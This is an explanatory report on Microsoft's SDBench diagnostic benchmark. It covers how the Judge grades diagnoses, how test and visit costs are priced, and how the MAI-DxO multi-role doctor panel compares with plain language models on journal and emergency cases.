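The published diagnosis for the 63-year-old woman was "Erdheim–Chester disease". MAI-DxO gave the same answer, which is a clear 5. Three invented answers show how the lower grades work. The grades here are illustrations based on the written instructions, and the Judge might grade the answers differently.

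"Erdheim–Chester disease limited to the tissue around the kidneys" would probably get a 4, which counts as correct. The core disease is right, but the location is partly wrong because the scans also showed thickened tissue around the heart and aorta. Treatment would be much the same because drugs for this disease act throughout the body.

The diagnosis "Erdheim–Chester disease and IgG4-related disease" should get a 3 because it contains the right answer but adds an unrelated disease the patient doesn't have. This rule prevents an agent from hedging by naming several diseases.

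"Retroperitoneal fibrosis" should get a 2. The term means scar tissue at the back of the abdomen, which fairly describes part of what the scans showed. But it doesn't name the cause, and the instructions specify a 2 for a manifestation without its cause.

Other answers are harder to score. Erdheim–Chester disease is one of several disorders in which white blood cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues. An agent might answer "a histiocyte disorder with a BRAF mutation", naming the gene from the real test result. This gives the right category without the specific disease, which suggests a 3. But the mutation helps determine which drug to use, so a doctor might treat the patient in much the same way, which suggests a 4. The score depends on which consideration the Judge gives more weight.

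Synthetic findings can also affect the grade. If the Gatekeeper invents X-rays that show changes in the leg bones, an agent might answer "Erdheim–Chester disease involving the leg bones". The case file has no such X-rays, so a Judge that checks the diagnosis against the file could treat the bone involvement as a wrong addition, even though it matches what the Gatekeeper reported. In most cases, the grade would probably drop by one level and the answer would still count as correct.

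### How often physicians agree with the Judge

Nori and colleagues had Microsoft's own physicians independently grade 112 diagnoses from the 56 hidden cases. Each case had one diagnosis from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and one from the physicians who took part in the study. The researchers then compared the graders' decisions on whether each diagnosis was correct with the Judge's.

They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the fact that two graders will agree fairly often by chance:

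kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.70 for the AI diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones, so at first sight the Judge seems noticeably less reliable on AI answers.

Most of that difference comes from the correction for chance. There were five disagreements in all. If the physicians gave one verdict per diagnosis, the two kappas fit only one split of those five, with three among the AI diagnoses and two among the human ones:

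| | AI diagnoses | Human diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 53 of 56 (95%) | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| Agreement expected by chance | about 82% | about 73% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Both graders accepted about 90% of the AI answers. Two people who accepted answers at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which leaves little room to do better than chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa a lot. Most of the human answers were wrong, but the split was less uneven. The Judge and the physicians disagreed on one more of the AI diagnoses than of the human ones.

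In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the Judge had been too strict, so the published scores may be slightly too low. By the same reconstruction, the physicians' verdicts would add one to three correct answers to the AI total of 56 and zero to two to the human total. That is a change of about five points at most, while the gap between the two groups was more than 70 points.

The sample is small, so the figures are rough. Three disagreements in 56 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 15%. The graders also worked for the company that built MAI-DxO, and they checked only its best version. A weaker system may give vaguer answers that fall more often on the border between scores of 3 and 4, where graders are most likely to disagree.

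Researchers can avoid the problem by grading everything themselves. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses of real emergency patients at three points between triage and admission. Grading by hand is harder with SDBench because there are more diagnoses. Nori and colleagues tested 15 ordinary language models in 2025, and running each on all 304 cases produces 4,560 diagnoses, not counting those from MAI-DxO or the physicians. At five minutes each, grading them would take 380 hours.

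### When the Judge and the agent are related

The main MAI-DxO results in 2025 came from a system running on o3, and o3 was also the Judge, so the model was effectively grading its own answers. It might score diagnoses higher when they are phrased the way it would phrase them. It might also make the same mistakes as the agent, such as treating two distinct diseases as variants of one.

The Judge's task limits this risk. The Judge has the published diagnosis and the case file, so it only has to compare two short descriptions, not solve the case. The check by physicians is also reassuring because it covered diagnoses made with o3 as both agent and Judge. Strong favoritism would have shown up as wrong answers that the Judge accepted, and there was at most one among the 56 AI diagnoses.

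A small grading bias could still matter when two AI systems have similar scores. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the best results in the 2026 study came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, although Microsoft also tried models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. On the journal cases, MAI-DxO raised GPT-5's accuracy by about four percentage points, or 13 of 304 cases. If the Judge misgraded 5% of those cases, it would get about 15 wrong. Many of those errors would affect GPT-5 with and without MAI-DxO equally and cancel out, but the rest could noticeably change such a small difference.

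The developers could also have unintentionally adapted MAI-DxO to the Judge. If they used the Judge's grades to decide which changes to keep, they may have kept some that only made answers more acceptable to the Judge. An instruction to leave out uncertain details might have this effect. Results on the 56 hidden cases would not reveal the problem, because the same Judge graded them.

The Gatekeeper, o4-mini, was also an OpenAI model. The results it invented reflect its own version of a typical case of a disease, which a related model might recognize more easily than another company's model would.

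Most of this would take little work to check. Judges from two or three other companies can regrade the final diagnoses without rerunning the agents. If the ranking of agents stays the same, using an agent and a Judge from the same model family is not a serious problem. Testing the Gatekeeper takes more work, because a new Gatekeeper would give new answers and every agent would have to work through the cases again.

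In the public release, the tester's chosen configuration determines which models serve as the Gatekeeper and the Judge, and the release page doesn't name either model. The physicians' checks from 2025 covered o4-mini and o3 with the instructions used then. A newer Judge might well be better, but its agreement with physicians would need to be measured, and scores from different configurations shouldn't be ranked together without that check.

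### What the cut-off hides

Nori and colleagues count grades of 4 and 5 as correct because the patient's care would be largely the same at either grade. This cutoff is sensible because a hospital cares more about whether the patient gets the right treatment than about whether the diagnosis has every qualifier.

The line between a minor and a major omission is not always clear, though. Nori and colleagues give "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" as two descriptions that could lead to identical treatment. Endocarditis is an infection of the heart's lining or valves. Doctors may start the same antibiotics in both cases, but the best drug for the following weeks depends on the bacterium. Whether leaving out its name is a minor or major omission therefore depends on which stage of treatment the grader considers.

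A single cut-off also discards information. An agent that gets a 3 by naming the right disease and one extra receives the same credit as an agent whose answer would harm the patient. Suppose two agents each diagnose 100 patients:

| Grade | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 or 2 | 15 | 5 |
| **Counted as correct** | **80%** | **75%** |

Agent A wins under the benchmark's rule, but Agent B gives the exact diagnosis far more often and is badly wrong in only five patients, compared with 15 for Agent A. Agent B would win easily with a cut-off at 3 or 5. Many doctors would prefer to work with Agent B, especially if they planned to check its answers. Nori and colleagues plot the score for each of the 56 hidden cases. A count of each grade for every system would make such differences easy to see.

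## Putting a price on questions and tests

Every SDBench exercise produces a dollar cost as well as a grade. Nori and colleagues added the cost to discourage agents from ordering every possible scan and biopsy. They also meant it to stand in for burdens that are harder to measure, such as how invasive a test is and how long its result takes.

### What a question costs

SDBench charges $300 per visit for questions and physical examination. A visit is a series of questions of any length that ends when the agent orders a test. If the agent then asks more questions, a new visit begins.

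In the case of the 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, MAI-DxO asked 15 questions before its first test and none afterward, so under this rule it paid for only one visit, at $300. In the hand sanitizer case, if all the questions came before the first test, tests made up $495 of the $795 bill.

Under this rule, the first question is expensive and the following ones are free, so an agent trying to save money should ask everything it can think of before ordering any tests. That is mostly a good habit, but asking even one more question after a blood test costs another $300, even if the patient is already in the hospital.

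The $300 visit fee affects the comparison with physicians. Nori and colleagues report that the physicians made one request at a time, while the AI systems could send several at once (MAI-DxO was limited to five questions or three tests per turn). The physicians averaged 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. A physician who asked all the questions before ordering tests paid for one visit, but one who alternated between questions and tests paid $300 for nearly every question, or up to about $1,980 per case. The preprint doesn't give the number of visits, so visit fees could account for anything from a tenth to two-thirds of the physicians' average bill of $2,963.

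Making one request at a time can also save money. When Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO this way on the 56 hidden cases, its accuracy stayed the same and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. This is probably because an agent that sees each result before ordering another test sometimes finds it doesn't need one. It is therefore unclear whether working one request at a time made the physicians look more or less expensive.

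### How a written order becomes a price

SDBench uses a language model to translate each order, which the agent writes in ordinary words, into one or more CPT codes, the standard US billing codes for medical services. It then looks up those codes in a table of 2023 prices that a large US health system published under a federal transparency rule.

Translating an order into billing codes can be tricky. In the 63-year-old woman's case, one order included a CT-guided needle biopsy, microscopic examination of the tissue, and stains for five markers. A US hospital would typically bill the needle procedure, the scan guidance and the laboratory work separately. If the model found only the code for the needle procedure, its price for the biopsy would be much too low.

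Nori and colleagues report that the system matched over 98% of requested tests to relevant codes, and that a language model estimated a price for the rest. The 98% figure measures how often the system found a code, which is easier than finding every code a professional biller would use. Fewer than 2% of tests went unmatched, but at about seven tests per case, up to one case in seven could include a price that a model estimated. The unmatched tests are probably unusual ones, such as new genetic tests, and their prices are hard to guess.

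*ActiveMedAgent* (2026), whose system chooses from a fixed set of evidence types, criticizes SDBench's free-form requests as harder to audit clinically. *EvoClinician* (2026) instead recommends a fixed price table that lists alternative names for each test, so that an agent can't avoid a charge by rewording its order. Tests missing from the table all get the same default price. In *GraphDx* (2026), a language model estimates the price of every test.

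A fixed price table is the easiest to check, but it would work badly for the NEJM cases, where agents order many rare tests and a default price could be wrong by thousands of dollars. A model can estimate a price for any test, but nobody can trace where its estimates came from. SDBench combines the two methods, which is a reasonable compromise. It would be more convincing if a professional biller had checked a sample of the codes, as physicians did with samples of the Gatekeeper's answers and the Judge's grades.

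In the public release, pricing happens after the evaluation, in a separate step that Nori and colleagues call "grounded costing." The name suggests that the estimates are still based on real price data, but the release page doesn't describe how the step works or which prices it uses. Dollar figures from the 2025 preprint may therefore not be comparable with newer ones, which could be based on a different price table. Because pricing is separate, a tester who has saved the agents' orders should be able to price them again with a different table without rerunning the agents.

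### A worked bill

In an invented example, the patient is a 70-year-old man with memory loss. The agent asks about his symptoms and medicines, then orders blood tests for markers of Alzheimer's disease and an MRI of the brain. After seeing the results, it asks how well he manages at home. It then orders an amyloid PET scan, which shows deposits of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and gives its diagnosis.

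*SCOPE-AD* (2026) describes an AI system that decides which tests to request for possible Alzheimer's disease, and lists the prices of these tests. The table below combines its prices with SDBench's visit rule. The last column shows the same work-up at a second hospital, with prices invented for comparison.

| Step | Published prices | Second hospital (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| First visit: symptoms and medicines | $300 | $300 |
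| Blood markers | $232 | $120 |
| MRI of the brain | $1,431 | $2,600 |
| Second visit: life at home | $300 | $300 |
| Amyloid PET scan | $2,975 | $2,000 |
| Diagnosis | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$5,238** | **$5,320** |

The second hospital charges 82% more for the MRI and a third less for the PET scan, but these differences happen to nearly cancel, so the totals are within 2% of each other. If the agent had made its diagnosis straight after the MRI, the bill would have been $1,963 at the published prices and $3,020 at the second hospital, or 54% more. So two price lists can give similar average costs over a whole benchmark but very different costs for an agent that tends to stop early.

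The two scans make up 84% of the bill at the published prices, so errors in the price of routine blood tests have little effect on the total. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark of decisions in general practice, prices a complete blood count at $30, while an example in *GraphDx*'s instructions prices it at $50. The $20 difference would change this bill by less than half a percent. It therefore makes sense to check SDBench's prices for scans, biopsies and genetic tests first.

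### List prices, negotiated prices and costs

A US hospital has several prices for the same test. The list price, or chargemaster price, is the official charge before any discount. Each insurer negotiates its own lower price, and patients who pay for themselves may also get a discount. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays its own rates. *Price Variability of Heart Transplant and Ventricular Assist Procedures* (2023) used all four kinds of price in a database covering 6,378 hospitals, and noted that hospitals did not have to publish what it costs them to provide a service.

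The hospital's cost of performing one more test can be very different from any of the prices. Suppose a hospital lists a CT scan at $3,000 and accepts $1,100 from a particular insurer. It already owns the scanner and employs the staff, so one more scan costs it only $200. If an agent decides that a patient doesn't need the scan, the insurer saves $1,100, but the hospital's spending falls by only $200. Only a patient who would have paid the full list price saves $3,000.

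The preprint doesn't specify which kind of price SDBench takes from the health system's table. If it uses list prices, the dollar amounts are probably well above what most insurers would pay. The ranking of agents could also be affected, because hospitals mark up some services much more than others. IBTimes UK noted that the 2026 results compare estimated expenses and do not show that any hospital saved money.

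Medicare's rates are one alternative. *MedAction* (2026), which describes a language model trained to diagnose over several turns, used them to price the tests in 100 difficult cases. These rates don't depend on a single hospital's bargaining, and other researchers can look them up. But they are still prices, set largely by formula, and *MedAction* calls its estimates directional because actual costs differ between institutions, countries and insurance plans.

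### How good the price data are

One US hospital often charges several times as much as another for the same test. The exact size of the variation is harder to determine, since two published prices may differ only because they cover different things.

Looking up an emergency visit by its billing code alone can easily give the wrong price. The Hilltop Institute's *Price Transparency* project, which combines hospital price files into state-level data, gives an example from Campbell County Memorial Hospital in Wyoming, where the price of CPT code 99285 for the insurer Cigna is $2,886.575. This code normally stands for a complex emergency department visit, but the hospital describes the item as "TRAUMA B ACTIVATION", which refers to calling out a trauma team. DoltHub (2023), a database company that collected hospital price files, found a similar problem with childbirth, where some prices include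 the baby's care and others don't.

SDBench also looks up prices by CPT code, so it could have this kind of error. A person reading the table would probably notice an odd description, but an automatic lookup might not flag it.

Converting a hospital's file into a usable format can also introduce errors. DoltHub relied on outside contributors for this and found their mistakes hard to detect, because badly converted data still load without an error message. It therefore kept the original entries next to the converted ones so that people could compare them.

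*Price Variability of Heart Transplant and Ventricular Assist Procedures* also found that many hospitals reported only some of the required kinds of price. Insurers must publish their negotiated prices too, but the Health Care Cost Institute's *Welcome to HealthPrices.org* describes their files as too large for an average consumer to download and read. In 2026, *Leveraging Health Care Price Transparency*, a report from PBGH, which represents large employers, still devoted a section to critical barriers to getting the data.

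SDBench uses a single health system's price table, which avoids combining thousands of inconsistent files. But any peculiarity of that system's prices affects every bill. The preprint doesn't name the system, so a surprising price is hard to check.

Still, a researcher could replace one hospital's prices with another's, or price the same orders at five or ten hospitals, without attempting a national average. Since January 2019, federal rules have required hospitals to post their standard charges in a machine-readable file and update them at least once a year. UC San Diego Health's *Price Transparency* page, for example, offers a file from April 2026.

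### What the bill leaves out

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates reflect US prices and exclude some costs related to testing, including physicians' time spent on reports, machine maintenance and patients' travel. eWeek's 2025 article *The Rise of the AI Doctor* added follow-up care and the patient's time and comfort to the list. Counting some of these costs could change which agent looks better.

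Price reflects discomfort and risk reasonably well when the choice is between a blood test and a biopsy, but poorly in other cases. *SCOPE-AD* lists a test for markers in spinal fluid at $574 and an amyloid PET scan at $2,975. Both can show signs of the amyloid deposits found in Alzheimer's disease. Collecting spinal fluid requires a needle in the lower back, while the PET scan requires only an injection into a vein and some time in a scanner. An agent that minimizes the bill will always choose the spinal fluid test. Many doctors would also choose it, but a real patient would have a say in the decision.

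SDBench doesn't charge for delay. Making one request at a time lowered MAI-DxO's average cost by $1,093 per case, but in a hospital it could mean waiting for each result before starting the next test. If the wait added a day in hospital that cost more than $1,093, the saving would disappear. The delay might also seriously harm a patient with a fast-moving infection. Nori and colleagues recognized this and reported their main results with batched requests, partly because clinicians considered batching more realistic.

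Scans also reveal things nobody was looking for. The CT scan of the 63-year-old woman showed cysts in her liver and a fibroid in her uterus, both of which are usually harmless. Some chance findings lead to more scans or a biopsy before doctors can be sure. If one scan in ten led to $1,000 of extra tests, scans would cost an average of $100 more than their listed price. SDBench's cost totals are therefore probably too low for agents that order many scans.

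Most importantly, the bill leaves out treatment and the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, because it ends when the agent gives its answer. An agent that asks one question and then names the wrong disease gets a $300 bill, even if the real patient would have spent months on a harmful drug.

*MedAction* shows how ranking models by test cost alone can mislead. Its base model, Qwen3.5-27B, had the lowest average test cost of the three models compared, at $841 per case, but got only 46% of the cases right. After further training, the same model averaged $1,011 per case and got 70% right. The base model's tests cost less partly because it stopped sooner, after about three turns on average instead of four.

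An incomplete work-up can look cheap because it leaves out tests the patient needs. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, a study of models answering in English and Polish, therefore compared costs only for plausible diagnoses where the model's recommended examinations had received a perfect score. This makes the costs more comparable, but it excludes the cases where a model failed, which are likely to include the hardest ones.

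Pricing each mistake, as Gorry did, would solve the problem, but someone would have to put a dollar value on a missed lymphoma, and people will disagree. Leaving that judgment to the reader is defensible as long as anyone who quotes the cost also quotes the accuracy.

### Whether the errors cancel out

Nori and colleagues call their cost estimates "first-order approximations" and argue that they still show relative trade-offs because every agent pays the same prices. This argument deals well with only some kinds of price error.

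Suppose agent A and agent B work through the same cases. The difference between their average bills is:

bill A − bill B = $300 × (vA − vB) + Σₜ (nA,t − nB,t) × pₜ

Here v is an agent's average number of visits per case, n is how often it orders test t per case, and pₜ is the price of that test. A test's price drops out of the formula if A and B order the test equally often, so an error in that price affects the comparison only when one agent orders the test more often than the other.

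The Alzheimer's prices can show both situations. Agents A and B each have one visit with every patient and order an MRI for everyone. Agent A also orders a PET scan for 20% of patients, while agent B orders spinal fluid markers for 80%.

| Prices used | Agent A | Agent B | Cheaper agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prices | $2,326 | $2,190 | B, by $136 |
| All test prices doubled | $4,352 | $4,080 | B, by $272 |
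| Only the MRI price doubled | $3,757 | $3,621 | B, by $136 |
| Only the PET price changed, to $2,000 | $2,131 | $2,190 | A, by $59 |

Doubling every test price preserves the ranking, as does doubling only the price of the MRI, which both agents always order. But cutting the PET price by a third reverses the ranking, which changes once the scan costs less than about $2,300. Both agents pay the same prices in every row, so equal prices alone don't make the comparison reliable.

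Errors of this kind are plausible because doctors and language models order tests differently. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, in 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those of physicians. Microsoft found that MAI-DxO, which is explicitly instructed to avoid wasteful tests, had lower costs than physicians. If an AI system and a doctor order different mixes of tests, an error in one price will usually affect one of them more.

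The visit charge could affect how MAI-DxO compares with physicians on cost. In 2025, the cheaper version of MAI-DxO that Microsoft highlighted cost about $570 less per case than the physicians. If the physicians averaged three visits per case and MAI-DxO one, the two additional visits would cost $600, more than the difference. A lower charge for return visits could then make the two about equal. The actual visit counts may be closer, but without them the 2025 saving is too small to rely on.

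Pricing errors are less likely to explain the 2026 result. According to IBTimes UK, MAI-DxO's tests cost between a half and a third as much as the physicians'. If the true costs were equal and the two groups ordered completely different tests, SDBench would have to overprice the physicians' tests by a factor of two to three relative to MAI-DxO's. If they ordered some of the same tests, the errors in the others would have to be even larger. Individual hospital prices can easily be that far off, but it would be surprising if the errors all went in the same direction. MAI-DxO probably did order a cheaper set of tests in the simulation, although the ratio could change considerably with another hospital's prices.

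A sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation with different assumptions, could replace much of this guesswork. For SDBench, it should report each agent's average bill under Medicare's rates and under the negotiated prices of several hospitals, both cheap and expensive. It should also vary the visit charge, perhaps from $0 to $600, and show how often the agents' ranking changes. For close comparisons, naming the test whose price matters most and the price at which the ranking reverses, like the $2,300 for the PET scan, would help.

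A benchmark should also report how much of each agent's bill comes from visits, from scans, and from prices estimated by a language model. Estimated prices matter little if they make up 1% of the bill, but if they make up 20% of one agent's bill and almost none of another's, they need checking before anyone ranks the two.

Most of this requires only the list of tests that each agent ordered and the number of visits. The budgeted version of MAI-DxO is an exception because it receives estimated prices while it works and can cancel tests that look too expensive. It might have ordered different tests with a different price list, so a researcher would need to run it again.

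## Running AI systems on the cases

Microsoft ran language models through SDBench both with a short, plain instruction and inside MAI-DxO's simulated panel of doctors. The difference between the two scores is the main evidence that the panel helps. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the quality of the plain instruction, because a poor one would make the panel look better than it is.

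### The baseline prompt

The baseline prompt from the 2025 study is about a hundred words long. It tells the model that it is a diagnostic assistant and should order tests and ask the patient questions to determine the diagnosis. Most of the rest explains the format. The model has to mark each test, question and diagnosis in a set way and can't mix tests and questions in the same turn.

The prompt doesn't mention prices, so a model has no particular reason to limit spending. It also contains no instruction to list possible diseases or look for evidence against the model's first idea. It introduces tests before questions, and its only guidance on how many of either to request is to request enough.

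Giving every model the same short prompt is a sensible way to compare models. The comparison with MAI-DxO is less even, because MAI-DxO's instructions cover what the baseline prompt leaves out.

### How the plain models did in 2025

Nori and colleagues gave this prompt to 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek families. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an older model, got 49.3% of the 304 journal cases right at an average cost of $2,745. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, got 78.6% right at an average cost of $7,850. Both its accuracy and its cost were the highest in the group.

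The more accurate models generally spent more. Those that ordered few tests got about 30% to 50% of the cases right, while those that got 70% to 79% right spent roughly $4,000 to $7,900 per case. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more accurate than Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus but spent less.

Nori and colleagues suggest that stronger models generate more possible diagnoses and then order the tests needed to confirm or exclude them. A weaker model that misses a possible diagnosis saves the price of testing for it, which they call a "false economy".

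That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't mean o3 needed $7,850 worth of tests. One version of MAI-DxO, also running on o3, got 79.9% of the cases right for $2,396. The same model did about as well for 70% less, so most of what it spent under the baseline prompt did not improve its accuracy. Stronger models do better mainly because they know more and choose better tests, but they also order many unnecessary ones.

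### How MAI-DxO works

MAI-DxO gives a single language model five roles to play. Microsoft designed them with physicians:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong |
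| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent |

In each round, the model writes a debate between these roles, then chooses whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. It should give a diagnosis only if its certainty is above a threshold. The Gatekeeper then replies, and the next round begins with the new findings.

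Some versions add a budget tracker. Before the panel places an order, a separate call to a language model estimates the total spent so far and the price of each proposed test. The panel can then cancel a test that costs too much.

In one debate from the transcript for the 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, the panel ordered the IgG4 test, and Dr. Test-Chooser added routine blood work and two markers of inflammation. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would point to Erdheim–Chester disease instead, but that the blood test was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Stewardship approved the order because it included no duplicates, no more than three tests, and nothing expensive.

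In the next round the panel ordered the biopsy. Dr. Test-Chooser added X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test on the same tissue, and Dr. Challenger noted that signs of lymphoma in the biopsy would change the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship approved everything again.

Each debate is only a few lines long. In this case Dr. Challenger didn't change the plan and Dr. Stewardship didn't veto anything, although both may have done more in other cases. The diagnoses are ranked, but the transcript shows no probabilities.

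Dr. Stewardship approved the biopsy under a "tissue-proof rule", which suggests that MAI-DxO's instructions require a tissue sample before certain diagnoses. Such a rule suits the journal cases because a pathologist usually supplies the answer in a CPC. It would be of little use for a patient with pneumonia or a kidney infection.

### Why one model might gain from playing five doctors

What a language model has already written affects what it writes next. A model that has just written a reason to doubt its leading diagnosis is more likely to order a test that could disprove that diagnosis. The baseline prompt does not require the model to write such a reason.

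One model plays all five roles in MAI-DxO, so the roles draw on the same training, whereas a cardiologist and a pathologist know different things. If the model has never learned about a disease, none of the roles can suggest it.

Microsoft AI's 2025 announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, called orchestrating multiple language models critical to managing complex clinical work. The preprint's experiments didn't test this, because a single model played every role in each run. A panel of models from different companies might have fewer shared blind spots, but MAI-DxO's reported scores can't show whether it would.

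### The five versions and their bills

Nori and colleagues tested five versions of MAI-DxO:

- **Instant Answer** gives a diagnosis from the case abstract alone.
- **Question Only** can question the patient but can't order tests, so every case costs $300, the price of one visit.
- **Budgeted** uses the budget tracker and has a maximum budget.
- **Unconstrained Budget**, which the preprint also calls "no budget", uses the full panel without tracking costs.
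- **Ensemble** runs several no-budget panels independently, and a further panel picks the best of their diagnoses.

Instant Answer would also help check for memorization. The abstracts contain so little information that a model with high accuracy on them may well be recalling the articles.

The ensemble's bill includes every test any of its panels ordered, with an adjustment for duplicates. Suppose three panels work on a case. All three order a $50 blood count, two order a $1,000 CT scan, and the third orders a $1,400 MRI instead. The tests would cost $3,550 if every order counted, but $2,450 if the patient has each test only once.

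The published averages fit the second method. A single no-budget run on o3 averaged $4,735, so even two runs would have cost $9,470 without an adjustment, but the whole ensemble averaged $7,184. The panels must have ordered many of the same tests.

This bill is still somewhat artificial, because the panels work separately. One panel may order an MRI when another panel already has the answer from a CT scan. Doctors who shared a patient's records would skip the second scan. The ensemble may also have an unfair advantage when several panels order the same test and the case doesn't include it, since the Gatekeeper could invent a different result for each panel, while a hospital would have only one result from that test.

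Here are the 2025 results on all 304 cases:

| System | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, baseline prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, baseline prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the panel mainly saved money. Compared with o3 under the baseline prompt, the no-budget version cost 40% less and got ten more cases right, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The budgeted version got four more right than the baseline. Only the ensemble was clearly more accurate, with 21 more correct diagnoses, and it cost nearly as much as the baseline.

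The panel raised accuracy much more for weaker models. The average gain across the models that Nori and colleagues tried was 11 percentage points. They had developed the system mainly with GPT-4.1, so the gains on other companies' models show that the instructions also help models they weren't tuned for.

They attribute weaker models' larger gains to the panel's structure, which requires a model to keep a list of diseases and choose tests systematically. This makes it less likely to stop early or overlook a rare disease. A strong model already does much of this without being told.

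### Where the two approaches part

In the hand sanitizer case, the same model, o3, did well in one setup and badly in the other. In the MAI-DxO run, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that a poison might be the cause because of the timing of the patient's illness. That led to the decisive question and kept the bill to only $795.

Under the baseline prompt, o3 spent $3,431 pursuing a possible diagnosis of antibiotic poisoning. The brain MRI and the EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, were reasonable tests if that diagnosis was already suspected, but they were a poor way to check it.

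The plain run failed because o3 never gave serious weight to a poison. The model had the medical knowledge, since it suggested a poison when it played Dr. Hypothesis. Dr. Stewardship's job of checking whether the panel could get the same information more cheaply also favors asking the patient before ordering a scan.

But this is one run of each system, and a language model can respond differently each time. On another attempt, o3 might have asked about hand sanitizer without any panel. Running the case twenty times with the panel and twenty times without it would show how often the panel makes a difference.

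Nori and colleagues also read various other cases where the two approaches disagreed, and report a similar pattern in which MAI-DxO often looked for contrary evidence and changed its working diagnosis, while plain o3 seemed to keep its first one. This is better evidence than a single case, but it can't show which role was responsible, because the model might have written the lines attributed to Dr. Challenger even without that role.

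### The 2026 results

For the *Science* paper, Microsoft ran MAI-DxO mainly on GPT-5. It got 83.2% of the 304 journal cases and 80.3% of the 325 emergency cases right, as IBTimes UK reported. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, gives the results with and without the panel:

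| Model and cases | Baseline prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, journal | 78.9%, about $8,400 | 83.2%, about $5,400 |
| GPT-5.5, journal | 72% | Nearly 87%, at slightly lower cost |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, journal | 46.4% | Nearly 69% |
| GPT-5, emergency | About the same as with MAI-DxO | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency | About 85% | About 85%, at similar cost |

The $5,400 comes from subtracting the reported saving of about $3,000. These amounts are estimated bills for visits and tests. Сизов mistakenly describes them as the cost of running the AI, which was about 15 cents per case for o3 in 2025.

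Microsoft also reported results for a cheaper setup, which, according to SMARTmania, reached 81% accuracy at less than half the cost of the approaches Microsoft compared it with. Similarly, the budgeted version in 2025 halved the cost and lost only two points of accuracy.

### Why the panel did little for the emergency cases

Microsoft's explanation, that gains shrink near the highest possible score, is only partly convincing. The panel barely helped GPT-5, which got about 80% of the emergency cases right, even though GPT-5.5's score of about 85% shows there was still room to improve.

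A limit on accuracy also can't explain why the panel failed to save money in the emergency cases. Even if accuracy could go no higher, the panel could still have reached the same diagnoses with fewer tests. On the journal cases, it cut GPT-5's costs by more than a third. A Microsoft spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel helps with the broader problem of improving both accuracy and cost, but it improved neither by much in the emergency cases.

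A likelier explanation is that the panel has less to correct with these patients. Their illnesses are often common, so a plain model probably names the right disease early and needs few tests to confirm it. That leaves no mistaken first impression for Dr. Challenger to question and few expensive tests for Dr. Stewardship to veto.

The Gatekeeper's invented results could also be part of the reason. If they make almost any sensible test point to the right answer, choosing tests carefully matters less.

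Comparing how many tests plain GPT-5 ordered per case in each set would help decide between these explanations. If it ordered far fewer for the emergency patients, there was less waste to cut, but if it ordered about as many, the panel's failure to save money would be harder to explain.

### Why GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 with a plain prompt

Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.5 got about 21 fewer journal cases right than the older GPT-5. That difference is near the limit of what chance could produce. A lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain it, because GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5 inside MAI-DxO and on the emergency cases.

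One possibility is that GPT-5.5 stops too early. The baseline prompt asks for enough questions and tests but lets the model decide what is enough. A model that tends to finish quickly could do well on an ordinary infection and badly on a case that needs six tests and a biopsy. MAI-DxO would largely correct this, because it requires the model to challenge its leading diagnosis and reach a certain level of confidence.

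The costs fit this explanation. MAI-DxO reduced the cost per case by about $3,000 with GPT-5 but only slightly with GPT-5.5. If MAI-DxO spent about $5,400 per case with both models, GPT-5.5 alone spent only a little more than that, compared with $8,400 for GPT-5 alone, and so ordered considerably fewer or cheaper tests. This inference fails if MAI-DxO spent much more with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.

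LeMagIT's article *GPT-5.5* reports that early testers found the model followed instructions too literally and needed more carefully written ones, although OpenAI had said it coped well with messy prompts. It also reports that GPT-5.5 produced about 40% less text than GPT-5.4 on a set of general tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. None of this testing involved SDBench, but a model that writes less and needs fuller instructions could well do worse with a hundred-word prompt.

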